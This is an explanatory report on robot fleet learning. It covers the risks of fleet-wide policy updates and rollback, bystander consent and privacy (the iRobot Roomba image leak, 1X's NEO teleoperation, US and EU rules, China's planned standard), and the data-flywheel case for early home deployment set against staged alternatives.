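An update can improve performance on some tasks and reduce it on others. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, none of the eight tasks scored lower after fleet learning. With HG-DAgger, however, the overall average rose from 76% to 85% while tea brewing fell from 64% to 60%. With a simpler way of estimating values, fleet learning raised the average from 84% to 88%, but freezer restocking fell from 100% to 92%. These falls may be chance, but an overall average would also hide a real one. The robots kept practising all eight tasks, so the results do not show what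 happens to a skill the fleet stops using. *Learning from Fleet Experience* cannot show this either, because each of its policies had only one task.

Updates are also likely to spread before people notice a problem. If the 96-robot fleet ran a bad policy for ten minutes before anyone noticed, it would complete about 240 episodes. Commercial fleets can be much larger. AGIBOT (2026) announced its 10,000th robot in March, saying that thousands were already at work and that their use was helping to refine the system. In June, AGIBOT (2026) announced its 15,000th. At the 96-robot fleet's pace, 1,000 robots sharing one policy would complete about 2,500 episodes in ten minutes.

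Field data can also bias the policy toward situations that robots already handle well. In the 96-robot run, each robot completed between 45 and 222 episodes, and some mostly succeeded while others mostly failed. The policy learns its movements only from successes, so a robot that works in a difficult spot contributes little. For example, a robot with 200 episodes and a 95% success rate supplies 190 examples, while one with 50 episodes and a 20% success rate supplies 10, although the second needs more help. The search reduces this bias by giving priority to successes that resemble the second robot's failures, but it cannot find a success that no robot has had.

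The store of successes is also limited in size. Under the paper's settings, it held roughly the latest 2,400 phone packaging successes, which the fleet could produce in about two hours. If a robot recovered from an unusual problem in the morning, the recording would probably be gone by late afternoon.

### Staged release and rollback

In a staged release, developers give a new policy to a few robots before the rest. *Physical AI* describes how this could work for a fleet that opens vials. After tests on recordings, in simulation and on test hardware, a small group of robots runs the new policy under supervision. The group covers the fleet's hardware versions and kinds of work, and other robots keep using the old policy for comparison. Developers have to compare hardware versions separately, because the fleet's average can improve while robots with one type of gripper get worse. If more caps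 start to slip, the release stops and the affected robots get no more work.

A small trial can detect a large drop in success but can easily miss a small rise in rare accidents. Suppose the old policy fails 2% of the time, and developers stop the release if the new one fails at least four of 50 trial episodes. An equally good policy would be stopped about 2% of the time, and one that failed 10% of its episodes would be stopped 75% of the time. But if the new policy raised the chance of breaking something in each episode from 0.1% to 1%, the trial would still have a 60% chance of showing no breakage.

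*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) tests a new policy while the old one stands by to finish the task. An episode can therefore succeed even though the new policy failed, so the system judges each skill separately. It also rechecks skills that earlier updates added, and restores the old policy if the new one falls short.

Restoring the policy may not be enough. In that system, the program that assigns work also keeps written advice about what the policy can do. Advice based on the failed version could lead the program to assign less work to the restored one, so the software corrects it and marks doubtful advice for retesting.

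Automatic rollback, which restores an earlier version after performance drops, can miss bad updates. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026) released three deliberately worsened versions of a robot's software modules in each of four runs. The system restored the previous version whenever the reward fell more than 15% below the median of the last three rounds. It caught all three bad versions in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the drops stayed within 15%. The paper therefore argues for a separate test before release as well as rollback afterwards.

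This rule can also miss a gradual decline, because the median falls along with the reward. If every update cut the reward by 7%, each new value would be at most about 14% below the median, and the rule would never trigger. After ten updates, the reward would have fallen by about half. Comparing each version with a fixed reference as well would catch this.

Rollback also depends on good records. *RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that links each policy to the exact data it was trained on, its test results, the approvals it needs and the version to restore if it fails. The software recommends whether to release the policy, hold it, roll it back or collect more data, and a person must confirm any release or rollback. *Physical AI* points out that rollback still cannot undo a spill.

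The papers on AGIBOT's two fleet projects describe some of these safeguards. *Learning from Fleet Experience* used held-out test robots and recorded which version of the policy chose each movement. Wang and colleagues numbered each snapshot of their training data. Neither paper describes a staged release or a rollback to an earlier policy. Both cover experiments, so they are weak evidence of how AGIBOT or other companies update customers' robots. Frequent updates also make any approval granted to a fixed machine less reliable, because a robot that an inspector tests in the morning may run a different policy by the afternoon.

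## Consent, privacy and ethics review for people near learning robots

The recordings that a fleet of robots learns from in the field also include whoever was in the room. A kitchen robot that films itself putting mugs in the sink may also film a resident in pyjamas, a letter from the bank and a child running past. The buyer or test volunteer has usually signed some form of agreement. Most of the others are bystanders, who neither operate the robot nor agreed to its use, but who also risk being injured by it.

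### Who has agreed to what

| Person | What they have typically agreed to | What the robot may record |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or test volunteer | Terms of sale or a test agreement | Daily routine, voice, layout and contents of the home |
| Other adults in the household | Nothing, unless someone asks them separately | The same, including moments of undress |
| Children | Nothing; a parent decides for them | Play, sleep, faces and voices |
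| Visitors | Nothing; they may not know about the robot | Face, voice and behaviour during a visit |
| Cleaners and carers | Nothing, or a condition of the job | Hours of their work, week after week |
| Office staff | An employment contract, perhaps a notice at the door | Movements, conversations, papers and screens |

A visitor can leave to avoid a robot, but a cleaner or an office worker may have to give up their job to do so. Staff may also find it hard to avoid a robot that moves around. AutoRT's software chose its robots' destinations partly at random, so people in its four office buildings could not easily predict where a camera would appear next.

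### The iRobot leak

In 2020, iRobot asked employees and paid volunteers to help it gather data at home with robot vacuums (Pringle, 2023). These were development versions of the Roomba J7 (PetaPixel, *Robot Vacuum Took Photo of Woman on Toilet*, 2022). The company wanted pictures of real homes so that its vacuums could learn to recognise obstacles. In Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online*, the reporter Eileen Guo traces the images from the testers' homes to iRobot's servers, and then to outside companies that label training data.

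One of those companies, Scale AI, received over two million images, according to HotHardware. It hired contractors around the world, including gig workers in Venezuela, to label the objects in each image. Some of these workers shared images in private Facebook and Discord groups where they discussed their work. One image showed a woman sitting on a toilet, and another showed a child.

*Screenshots from Roomba video recording of a woman on the toilet* (Guo, 2022) first reported the story in MIT Technology Review that December. The magazine had obtained 15 images, but nobody outside the groups where they were shared knows how many others circulated. If only one in 10,000 of the roughly 2 million images sent to Scale AI showed something intimate, there would have been about 200.

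iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures. Its chief executive, Colin Angle, stressed that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements, and not from customers. Nearly a dozen participants in iRobot's data collection then contacted the magazine, and several shared what they had signed. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) describes the documents.

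The main document was a test agreement of about 1,300 words. Half a dozen people signed similar versions of it between 2019 and 2022. Testers agreed that iRobot could use text, video, images and audio for purposes that included machine learning and object detection. iRobot promised to vet outside vendors and hold them to strict confidentiality. It also encouraged testers to remove anything sensitive, including children, from any space where the robot operated. A parent who lives with a child can hardly keep the child out of those spaces several times a week for weeks. Testers received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for taking part.

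The agreements that testers shared did not disclose that other people would look at the images. A tester who read "machine learning" could reasonably have thought that only a computer would sort the pictures. One participant expected people to review only the cases that software could not handle. Some American testers were also surprised that their data had left the country, because the clause about foreign servers covered only participants outside the United States.

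A company spokesperson disputed part of this account, saying that tests involving labelled images had their own terms and that the people who came forward might not have taken part in the project behind the leak. The documents are therefore good evidence of what iRobot generally asked its testers to sign, but weaker evidence of what the woman in the photograph signed.

A clearer form would have fixed only part of the problem. One tester, who works in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the collection responsibly but still objected to a system that let a contractor export the pictures, a flaw that no consent form can make up for. The form also asked one person to consent for everyone in the home, as Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project pointed out to the magazine. A tester could not consent on a flatmate's behalf, even after understanding the whole form.

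iRobot said that it had notified the people in the 15 images. It did not answer when the magazine asked whether it would notify other participants, and those who had come forward reported hearing nothing.

### What NEO's buyers have agreed to

NEO is a soft-bodied humanoid, 168 centimetres tall, that the company 1X sells for housework. It can intrude more on a household than a robot vacuum cleaner because 1X's employees can look through its cameras and move its arms.

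The company's terms contain little about these recordings. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) bind only the person who places the order, who also declares that they have read and consent to 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025). That policy covers contact details, payments, cookies and use of the website. It does not mention images or sound recorded by a robot, other members of the household, or visitors. 1X also states there that its website is not aimed at children and that it does not knowingly collect their personal information, but a robot that folds a family's laundry will almost certainly film the family's children.

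A person who pre-orders consents to a policy that does not describe the robot's main privacy risk. Buyers must accept separate terms of sale when they pay. Those terms may cover the recordings, but they cannot bind a guest who has never seen them. The October 2025 documents may also have changed by the time a robot arrives.

Most of what 1X promises about privacy appears in descriptions of the product instead. Ynetnews' *NEO* and other outlets reported the concerns when pre-orders opened, and SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, from the Czech technology site, describes the safeguards as they stood in late 2026:

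| Safeguard | How it works | What it leaves open for a bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled sessions | The owner books a time and lets the operator in by voice or phone | A guest has no say in the timing |
| Indicator lights | Rings at the robot's ears change colour while an operator is connected | A guest has to know what the colour means |
| Blurring | Software blurs people in the operator's view | It does not hide letters, possessions or voices |
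| No-go areas | The robot stays out of rooms that the owner marks | The owner chooses the rooms |
| Data-sharing choice | The owner can stop 1X from using the data to improve the robot | A guest has no such setting |

1X calls the remote sessions Expert Mode. The operator is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, the operator can also hear through the robot. The robot learns from the session, so it should need less help with similar work next time.

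Blurring has to work almost perfectly to protect people. If a guest is in view for ten minutes at 30 frames a second, software that detects the guest in 99% of frames would still leave them unblurred in 180 of 18,000 frames. The misses would probably cluster in unusual views, such as a reflection in a mirror or a child lying on the floor.

The lights signal that a person is driving the robot, not that it is recording. When NEO works alone, it sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers to complete a task, though 1X says it does not store this data there. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes 1X's statement that data from real-world tasks builds the robot's intelligence, that the company does not sell this data or use it to profile owners, and that owners can opt out. A guest's actions may therefore end up in training data even if the lights do not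 change colour.

Owners can also control the robot from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset. The scheduling rules for 1X's staff don't protect a cleaner whose employer watches them through the robot, or a person whose partner does the same.

These safeguards are all company promises, and outsiders can test them properly only once ordinary customers have the robots. Few, if any, customers had one by late 2026. 1X (2026) announced in April that its California factory could build 10,000 NEOs a year, that customers had reserved more than that within five days, and that the first robots were going to its own laboratory and to internal home tests. SMARTmania reports that employees took the early robots home and that some American customers expected theirs before the end of the year. A reservation required only a refundable $200 deposit, and neither the reservations nor the factory's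 capacity shows how many robots are in homes.

### When ethics review applies

Universities routinely send studies involving people to an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States. The federal regulation behind the US system, the Common Rule, covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund. It defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge.

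Under the Common Rule, a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher does one of two things:

- obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, and uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Private information includes information about behaviour in a setting where a person can reasonably expect not to be observed or recorded. Intervention includes changing someone's surroundings for research.

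Suppose a university uses federal money to teach a robot to sort office rubbish. Staff are human subjects if the researchers film them to study how they react to the robot, but almost certainly not if the researchers only weigh the rubbish. Review boards could reasonably disagree about whether people are human subjects when a camera recording the bins catches them by accident. Someone at a shared waste station can expect colleagues to see them, but someone alone in a closed office may expect privacy. The answer may also depend on whether the researchers can identify anyone in the pictures, and on whether they are collecting information about the people at all.

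Even when the rule applies, a review board can waive consent if the study poses no more than minimal risk, would be impracticable without the waiver, and does not harm the subjects' rights or welfare. A project that blurs faces immediately might qualify, but one in which a heavy robot arm explores near people would have more trouble meeting the minimal-risk condition.

Under the definition, a passer-by whom a learning robot could injure is not a human subject if the researchers collect no information about that person. Ethics review therefore cannot replace a safety assessment.

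The federal Common Rule usually does not cover research that companies fund themselves. Some states go further. Maryland, for example, requires all research with human subjects in the state to follow the federal rules. Even there, a company can argue that its work is not research because it aims to improve a product, not to produce generalisable knowledge. Projects that involve clearly private behaviour, such as in bathrooms and bedrooms, can therefore go ahead without ethics review.

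Robot-learning papers report robots, episodes and success rates but seldom discuss ethics review or consent for passers-by, although nobody seems to have counted how often they do. Herzog and colleagues describe the office workers as a source of realistic waste, and people appear in AutoRT's task filter as something the robot must not pick up. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, asks authors whether a review board approved any research with human subjects. Authors who do not consider passers-by to be subjects can answer that the question does not apply.

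Researchers can avoid many consent and privacy problems by choosing where they collect data. In Herzog and colleagues' robot classrooms, for example, the people present worked on the project, but the scenes were less realistic than those in ordinary offices.

### Data-protection duties in Europe

European law protects bystanders whether or not a project counts as research. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when someone can identify a person from a recording, and it places most duties on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use the data.

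An owner who uses a robot only for household chores may be exempt from the GDPR, which does not cover purely personal or household activities. But in the 2014 Ryneš case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same exemption in an earlier law did not cover a home security camera that also filmed a public footpath. An owner who sends a robot to answer the front door might face a similar argument. A company that trains its models on the robot's recordings cannot use the owner's exemption.

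The company needs a legal basis for that training, and consent would be difficult to use. Under the GDPR, consent must be an informed, active choice. Silence or inactivity does not count, and neither does a setting that shares data until the owner switches it off. An owner cannot consent for an adult guest. Employees' consent is also doubtful, because they may fear the consequences of refusing.

A company would more likely rely on its legitimate interests. It would then have to weigh them against the interests of the people recorded, taking into account what those people could reasonably expect, and let them object. A dinner guest probably does not expect to be recorded to train a robot. The company must also tell people about the collection, keep data no longer than necessary and, where the risk is high, assess it in advance. These rules will matter more for NEO from 2027, when 1X plans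 to expand beyond the United States.

### China's planned standard for humanoids

China's industry ministry invited comments from 3 to 9 December on a plan to write a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots, according to 周 and 张's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), published by the state news agency Xinhua. The consultation is about the decision to write the standard, although some foreign coverage describes it as a draft. The ministry published plans for eight other mandatory standards at the same time, including electrical and mechanical safety. Each has 18 months for drafting, according to 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026), so the finished texts are unlikely before mid-2028.

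The planned standard would require informed authorisation, automatic protection in private settings, encrypted storage of biometric data and deletion within set time limits. Robots would also have to identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on. Xinhua's summary refers to users but not visitors. Of these requirements, automatic protection could help visitors most, because it would not depend on anyone's signature or on the owner remembering to turn it on.

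Manufacturers would also have to ensure that all data on a robot is irreversibly erased when the robot is scrapped, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). For a robot in a fleet learning loop, this would cover only part of the data, since the company's servers may also hold the recordings and the policy trained on them. AGIBOT, which runs such loops, was one of the companies that helped draft the standard, according to 聯合新聞網's *怕人類愛上機器人*.

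### A tradesperson who keeps a copy

Supporters of remotely operated home robots compare them to a visiting tradesperson. A plumber sees the bathroom and the family photographs, and homeowners don't ask their guests for consent before letting one in. NEO owners also get controls that a plumber doesn't offer, such as blurring and rooms that the operator cannot enter. A company could also keep a log of everything its operators do, which would make misconduct easier to prove.

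Comparing the robot to a visiting plumber is fair for the live session, though a guest can see a plumber and close a door on him. The comparison is much weaker for the recording, because a company may store it, send it abroad and show it to strangers, as happened with the Roomba images.

Opt-outs answer part of this objection, because a NEO owner can refuse to share data and still use the robot. SMARTmania reports that 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. In eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help*, he concedes that the product is not for everyone. People who object can choose not to buy it, but visitors, children and cleaners have not agreed to this contract. In practice, their protection depends on the owner's courtesy, and the New Atlas reviewer reminds readers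 to warn guests before the robot opens the door.

Opting out after a recording has been used for training may also be too late. Training adjusts a policy's internal numbers a little for each example, so deleting a recording does not reverse the changes it caused. The only certain method is to train again from a version that never used the recording. TechRadar quotes the lawyer Kathleen McGee as warning that it is virtually impossible to undo training on sensitive data completely. In a fleet like Wang and colleagues', a recording can enter training within minutes, so it would probably already have been used by the time a visitor objected the next morning.

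The privacy risk of training on recordings of people depends on the model. A policy that outputs only arm movements is unlikely to reveal a guest's face, but a model that generates video is riskier because image generators have sometimes reproduced pictures from their training data. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in a 2024 opinion that regulators cannot assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous and must examine each case. Some people may also object to helping train a commercial product even if nobody could recognise them in it.

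Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, the company behind a photo app, to delete models and algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. These orders are a strong deterrent, but a single guest has no practical way to obtain one. With records that link each policy to its training data, as *RoboLineage* proposes, a company could at least tell which versions a recording had influenced. If blurring keeps the company from identifying a guest, it may not be able to find the recordings the guest wants removed.

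Keeping a bystander's data out of training is easier than removing it afterwards. A company could hold recordings for a day before using them, train only on image regions around the gripper, or give the robot a pause button that anyone in the room can press. Holding data for a day would make little difference to a robot that updates overnight, but it would rule out learning from each episode within minutes.

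## The case for deploying robots early to gather data

Some companies sell home robots before the robots can do most housework by themselves, partly because they want the data that customers' homes would supply. Their reasoning is the data flywheel, the claim that deployed robots produce data that improves them, which leads to more deployment and more data. It has four premises:

1. Robots lack real data more than they lack anything else.
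2. Deployed robots supply that data cheaply.
3. The data makes the robots better.
4. Better robots sell more, so the cycle speeds up.

The argument justifies putting robots in homes now only with a fifth premise, that no safer source of data would work nearly as well.

### Who makes the argument

Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, makes the case most directly. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," he told the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Futurism. He describes a social contract with NEO's first buyers, but it is limited because each owner who opts out of data sharing leaves 1X with one fewer home to collect data from.

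Figure, the Californian maker of humanoids, agrees that data is scarce. Its chief executive, Brett Adcock, considers data coverage the main remaining obstacle to a general-purpose robot, according to a summary of an interview in TBPN Digest (2026). Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026. It writes in *Project Go-Big* that human-level intelligence in the home "requires robots that learn from the world at scale", but it gets much of its data from videos of people.

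According to The Robot Report, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, believes that training on vast amounts of data will give humanoids the skills of surgeons and butlers within a few years. Tesla already collects driving data from its customers' cars, which makes it the usual precedent for the flywheel. All three companies would profit if the argument were right, so its premises need checking against other evidence.

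### How scarce robot data is

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the best-known estimate of the shortage of robot data in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025). He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest collection of robot data reported at the time held about one year's worth.

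The biggest models train on tens of trillions of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, according to Potter's *How to Train Your Robot* (2026). At three words to every four tokens, someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, would need about 119,000 years to read 20 trillion tokens. Potter adds that people have already written roughly 300 trillion tokens of good text, and that robotics has no public stock of data to match it. The largest open collection of robot demonstrations holds only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

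Goldberg's conclusion that a general-purpose robot is 100,000 years away at current rates illustrates the size of the problem, but collection rates have already changed. Davison reports in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that Scale AI says it collected more than 100,000 hours of robot data in one year. That is over 11 years' worth, although Scale sells such data and has a reason to advertise the total.

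The comparison also assumes that a robot needs as many hours of experience as a language model needs of reading, and nobody knows whether it does. A robot that records 50 steps a second logs 180,000 sets of commands an hour, compared with about 19,000 tokens in an hour of reading, but most of those commands barely differ from the ones before. Robots are short of data, but the size of the shortage is uncertain, and Potter treats the amount they will need as an open problem.

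### What deployed robots could supply

Suppose 10,000 robots, about the number of NEOs that customers have reserved, each worked two hours a day:

$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 365 = 7.3 \text{ million robot-hours a year}$$

That is 73 times what Scale AI reported, or about 833 years of experience every year. At that pace, Goldberg's gap would take 120 years to close, while a million robots would close it in about 14 months. Tesla plans to have the capacity to build a million Optimus humanoids a year, a plan that the Los Angeles Times' *The robot puppeteers of Silicon Valley* (2026) calls "unbelievable".

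Early deployment also looks like a cheap way to gather data. The same article reports that the San Francisco company Encord charges up to $1,000 for an hour of training data. A household that rents NEO for $499 a month and uses it two hours a day pays 1X about $8 an hour, so 1X receives money for data that it would otherwise have to buy.

But collecting data in homes takes labor. If operators drove the robots for a quarter of the time, 1X would need about 900 full-time staff for 10,000 homes. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of teleoperated data ends up being useful for training. Households also face broken dishes and the risk of injury, which the price of the data doesn't include.

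### Whether the data is worth having

Chris Paxton, a robotics researcher, disputes the third premise in It Can Think's *How Much Is Robot Deployment Data Worth?*. He argues that customers will pay for a robot only if it succeeds in about 97% to 99.9% of attempts, and that the easiest way to reach that level is to narrow the task, for example by fixing the lighting, the parts and their positions. The robot then sees the same thing all day, he says, so the recordings no longer help with any other task.

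Useful failures also become rare as the robot improves. A robot that finishes an attempt every four minutes fails about every 40 minutes at a 90% success rate, but only about every 67 hours at 99.9%. Paxton gives the example of a nut-inserting robot at Xiaomi whose success rate took about four months to rise from 90.2% to 98%.

The range of possible scenes is enormous. By Paxton's count, it takes 18 numbers to describe the position of a wheeled robot with two arms, and six more for each object nearby. With ten objects and only ten possible values for each number, there are $10^{78}$ combinations, close to the number of atoms in the known universe. Most are irrelevant, but a robot that repeats one job samples almost none of the relevant ones.

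Paxton cites Tesla's cars as evidence that a large quantity of data is not enough. Millions of miles of driving did not produce a robotaxi that works by itself, and Tesla put human supervisors in its robotaxis in Austin to collect interventions. Goldberg cites Waymo's driverless taxis as a working data flywheel, along with the package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded. In four years, Ambi's machines sorted over 100 million packages and recorded 22 years of data, or about seven seconds per package. Goldberg says this experience helped the machines learn to stack packages, a very different skill. If so, data from a narrow task transfers to related tasks better than Paxton expects, though warehouse work still differs greatly from clearing a kitchen counter.

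Paxton makes an exception for homes, where objects and requests keep changing, which makes 1X's case stronger than a warehouse company's. But he calls remote help in homes an "excruciating, difficult way" to collect the right data, because a person has to step in whenever the robot encounters something new.

Much of the variety in household data comes from visiting many homes, and relatively little from staying in one. A kitchen robot that clears the same counter with the same mugs every evening will collect repetitive data, much as a factory robot does. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 50 hours in a home contain most of what is new there. Then 10,000 homes would yield 500,000 valuable hours, about 7% of the 7.3 million. A company could collect those hours in a year with 250 robots that each worked 2,000 hours and moved from home to home. Long stays would still add rare events, such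 as a flood under the sink or a visiting dog, but the company would not need to sell 10,000 robots to get most of the variety.

Experiments in which larger robot fleets learned better support using large fleets. They do not settle whether robots should be sold to the public early to gather data, because the robots in them practised set tasks with staff nearby.

The cycle in the fourth premise is hard to start. Deepak Pathak, chief executive of the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that robots face a "chicken-and-egg problem" because they have to be useful before customers will let them generate good data, and making them useful takes a lot of data. Accidents can also stop the cycle. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian whom another car had struck. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors, Cruise's owner,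 stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

### Helix 2.5 and data from people

In September 2026, Figure published a test that bears directly on the fifth premise. Figure first trained its new model, Helix 2.5, on Index, a collection of recordings of people's everyday activities. It then trained the model for three chores with data collected outside the test homes, and sent its humanoids into 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Wallstreetcn's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家"考核家务"* gives a detailed account.

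The scoring was strict. According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), the rules were:

- **Tidying a living room:** the robot had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, with at most one minute per toy.
- **Folding towels:** the four corners of each towel had to meet within an inch, in at most three minutes.
- **Making a bed:** the pillows and both corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the bed and lie smooth, with one minute for each pillow and each side.

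Partially completed chores received no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. Figure used a single version of the model for each chore, did not adjust it between homes, and had evaluators score attempts without knowing which model they were watching.

ifeng's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A model with the same design and task data but no training on the Index recordings succeeded in 9%. No chore in the test made up more than 1.9% of Index, so at least 94% of the recordings showed other activities. Figure also says that Helix 2.5 matched its predecessor with half as much task data, although the predecessor had trained where it was tested.

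Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are the company's own figures and that no outside group has reviewed them. The gap between 9% and 56% is far too large to be due to chance, and the controlled comparison is the right way to measure the effect of Index. The result is less useful for judging what living with a robot would be like. A household that asked for three chores a day, each with a 56% chance of success, would get all three done on about 18% of days. The test also measured completed chores, but a family with a toddler would care more about how often staff had to step in for safety.

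Still, the main gain came from data collected without robots. According to Леви in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*, over 86,000 people a week contribute recordings through a phone app and wearable cameras, and Index grows by about 35 minutes of video every second. That is about 18 million hours a year, two and a half times the output of the 10,000 home robots above.

Human video also has limits, because it contains no robot commands or force measurements and is expensive to prepare. An industry expert put the preparation at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, compared with about 100 yuan for the filming, according to EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits*. Some robot data seems necessary too. Physical Intelligence found that its models represented human and robot recordings very differently until it had pretrained them on a large, varied collection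 of robot data. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 on human recordings alone, which suggests that enough human data can replace much of the robot data, but the model still needed separate training for each chore.

Epoch AI warns that most robot demonstrations come from systems tuned to one task in one setting, and that nobody should assume a skill transfers unless a test shows it. Helix 2.5 transferred its skills to new homes for three chores. Pouring, cooking and lifting a person out of a chair remain untested.

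### A reliable product first

To address the data gap, Goldberg recommends that a company first build a machine that does one job reliably, then collect data from its use. The machine would rely on what he calls good old-fashioned engineering, which includes motion planning, geometry and control methods that engineers can analyse step by step. Learned models would fill in where these methods fall short. Engineers can test, repair or replace each part separately, which is also a safety advantage over a single network that changes every night.

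*Many Small Steps for Robots, One Giant Leap for Mankind* (McCormick and Beard, 2026), co-written by Evan Beard, who runs the robot maker Standard Bots, makes a similar case from the commercial side. It contrasts companies that stay in the laboratory until they have a general robot with companies that sell robots for narrow jobs now. It ranks jobs by variability: what the robot handles, where it works, how complex the task is, who is nearby, how clear the instructions are, and what happens after a mistake. Handling identical parts in a caged cell is at the easy end, and working in a home is close to the hard end on every count.

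Beard also wants robots in the field early, because each failure shows where the model breaks. So the two camps disagree more about where to deploy robots than when. A company can follow Beard's advice and still keep its first robots away from children for years.

Paxton's criticism applies in full to the engineering strategy, since a reliable narrow product yields repetitive data. Goldberg himself accepts that learned models will eventually surpass engineered ones, which makes some of the engineering temporary. He still defends the strategy because he doubts that the public or investors will wait very long for a general robot, and a working product earns money while it collects data.

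A third camp expects robots to need little learning in customers' homes. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder predicts that robots will be trained much like language models, first by imitation on a very large scale and then by reinforcement learning in simulation. If he is right, most of the trial and error will happen where mistakes can't injure anyone, although simulators still model contact and soft objects poorly.

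### Who bears the risk of going first

Early deployment puts robots into homes when the robots are least capable, around people who are least prepared to deal with them. At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, workers on Figure's ten-month pilot had extra safety barriers and partitions, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A five-year-old in a kitchen would have no barriers or safety training. Epoch AI suggests that slow robots could work while their owners are out. This would protect people from collisions, but nobody would be there to notice a pan left on the stove.

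The timing matters because harm depends on both the accident rate and the hours of use. If an early robot injured someone once in 100,000 hours, the fleet of 10,000 would injure 73 people a year. If a year of testing beforehand cut the rate to a tenth, the same fleet would injure about seven. Nobody knows the real rates, which is a reason to test. If the 250 travelling robots completed their 500,000 hours without an injury, that would show with 95% confidence that the rate was below about one in 167,000 hours.

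Delaying deployment also has drawbacks. Goldberg points to ageing populations without enough workers, and a home robot that could safely help a frail person stay independent would be very valuable. That benefit would justify some early risk if current robots delivered it. But a robot with basic autonomy, whose harder tasks go to a remote operator, offers much less, so its buyers lose little by waiting a year.

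Competition pushes companies to deploy early. If the flywheel works, the first company to start it will collect the most data and pull further ahead, so each month of extra testing seems to help a rival take the market. The Los Angeles Times reports that Figure aims to build 12,000 humanoids a year. According to Wikiwand's *Figure AI*, the company's former head of product safety sued it in November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising concerns that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull.

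The pressure to hurry depends on the third premise. If Paxton is right that most deployment data adds little, a company loses little by deploying second, and the race to deploy is partly a mistake.

### Staged alternatives

Companies can also collect data in settings where fewer unprepared people bear the risk:

| Setting | Data gained | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|
| People recording their own chores | Millions of varied hours, without robot commands or forces | Those in the picture, through loss of privacy |
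| Fenced factory site | Precise but repetitive: the BMW robot moved over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, one every 50 seconds | Trained workers behind barriers |
| Rented homes | New rooms, furniture and objects, but little about living with people | Test staff |
| Staff homes | Daily life in a small number of households | Employees who know the robot, and their families and guests |
| Paid test homes | As many kinds of household as the company pays for | Volunteers, other residents and guests |
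| Open sale | The most hours, including rare events and customers' real requests | Buyers, children and visitors |

1X already uses staff homes, and Figure has used both a fenced site and rented homes. Staff homes give the first evidence about families, but employees tend to live near the company, earn similar incomes and have a stake in the product, so they may hesitate to report that the robot frightened their child. Paid test homes cover a wider range of people. As iRobot's testers found, payment doesn't protect anyone's privacy, so every adult in the home would need to agree.

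The 250 travelling robots would also work in paid homes, and the cost looks manageable. One supervisor beside each robot, at an assumed $50 an hour, would cost $25 million for 500,000 hours. Paying each of the 10,000 households $500 would add $5 million. The $30 million total excludes travel and the robots, but it is less than a third of what Figure planned to spend on data in 2026. This weakens the fifth premise considerably, at least for companies that can already raise money on that scale. A small company that needs sales to survive has a harder choice.

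A company can use the results of each stage to decide whether to start the next. It might move from rented homes to staff homes only after a set number of hours without a harmful contact, and to paid homes only once supervisors rarely have to stop the robot. It could also relax one restriction at a time, for example by allowing plastic dishes before glass and adults before children. Fortune (2026) published a similar proposal in January that makers of home robots copy the car industry and solve one problem at a time.

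Open sale would come last and could begin with a few hundred households, because some rare events will appear only after months in the same home. A company that skips the earlier stages might save a year or two, but it exposes its customers' families to risks that those stages would have reduced.
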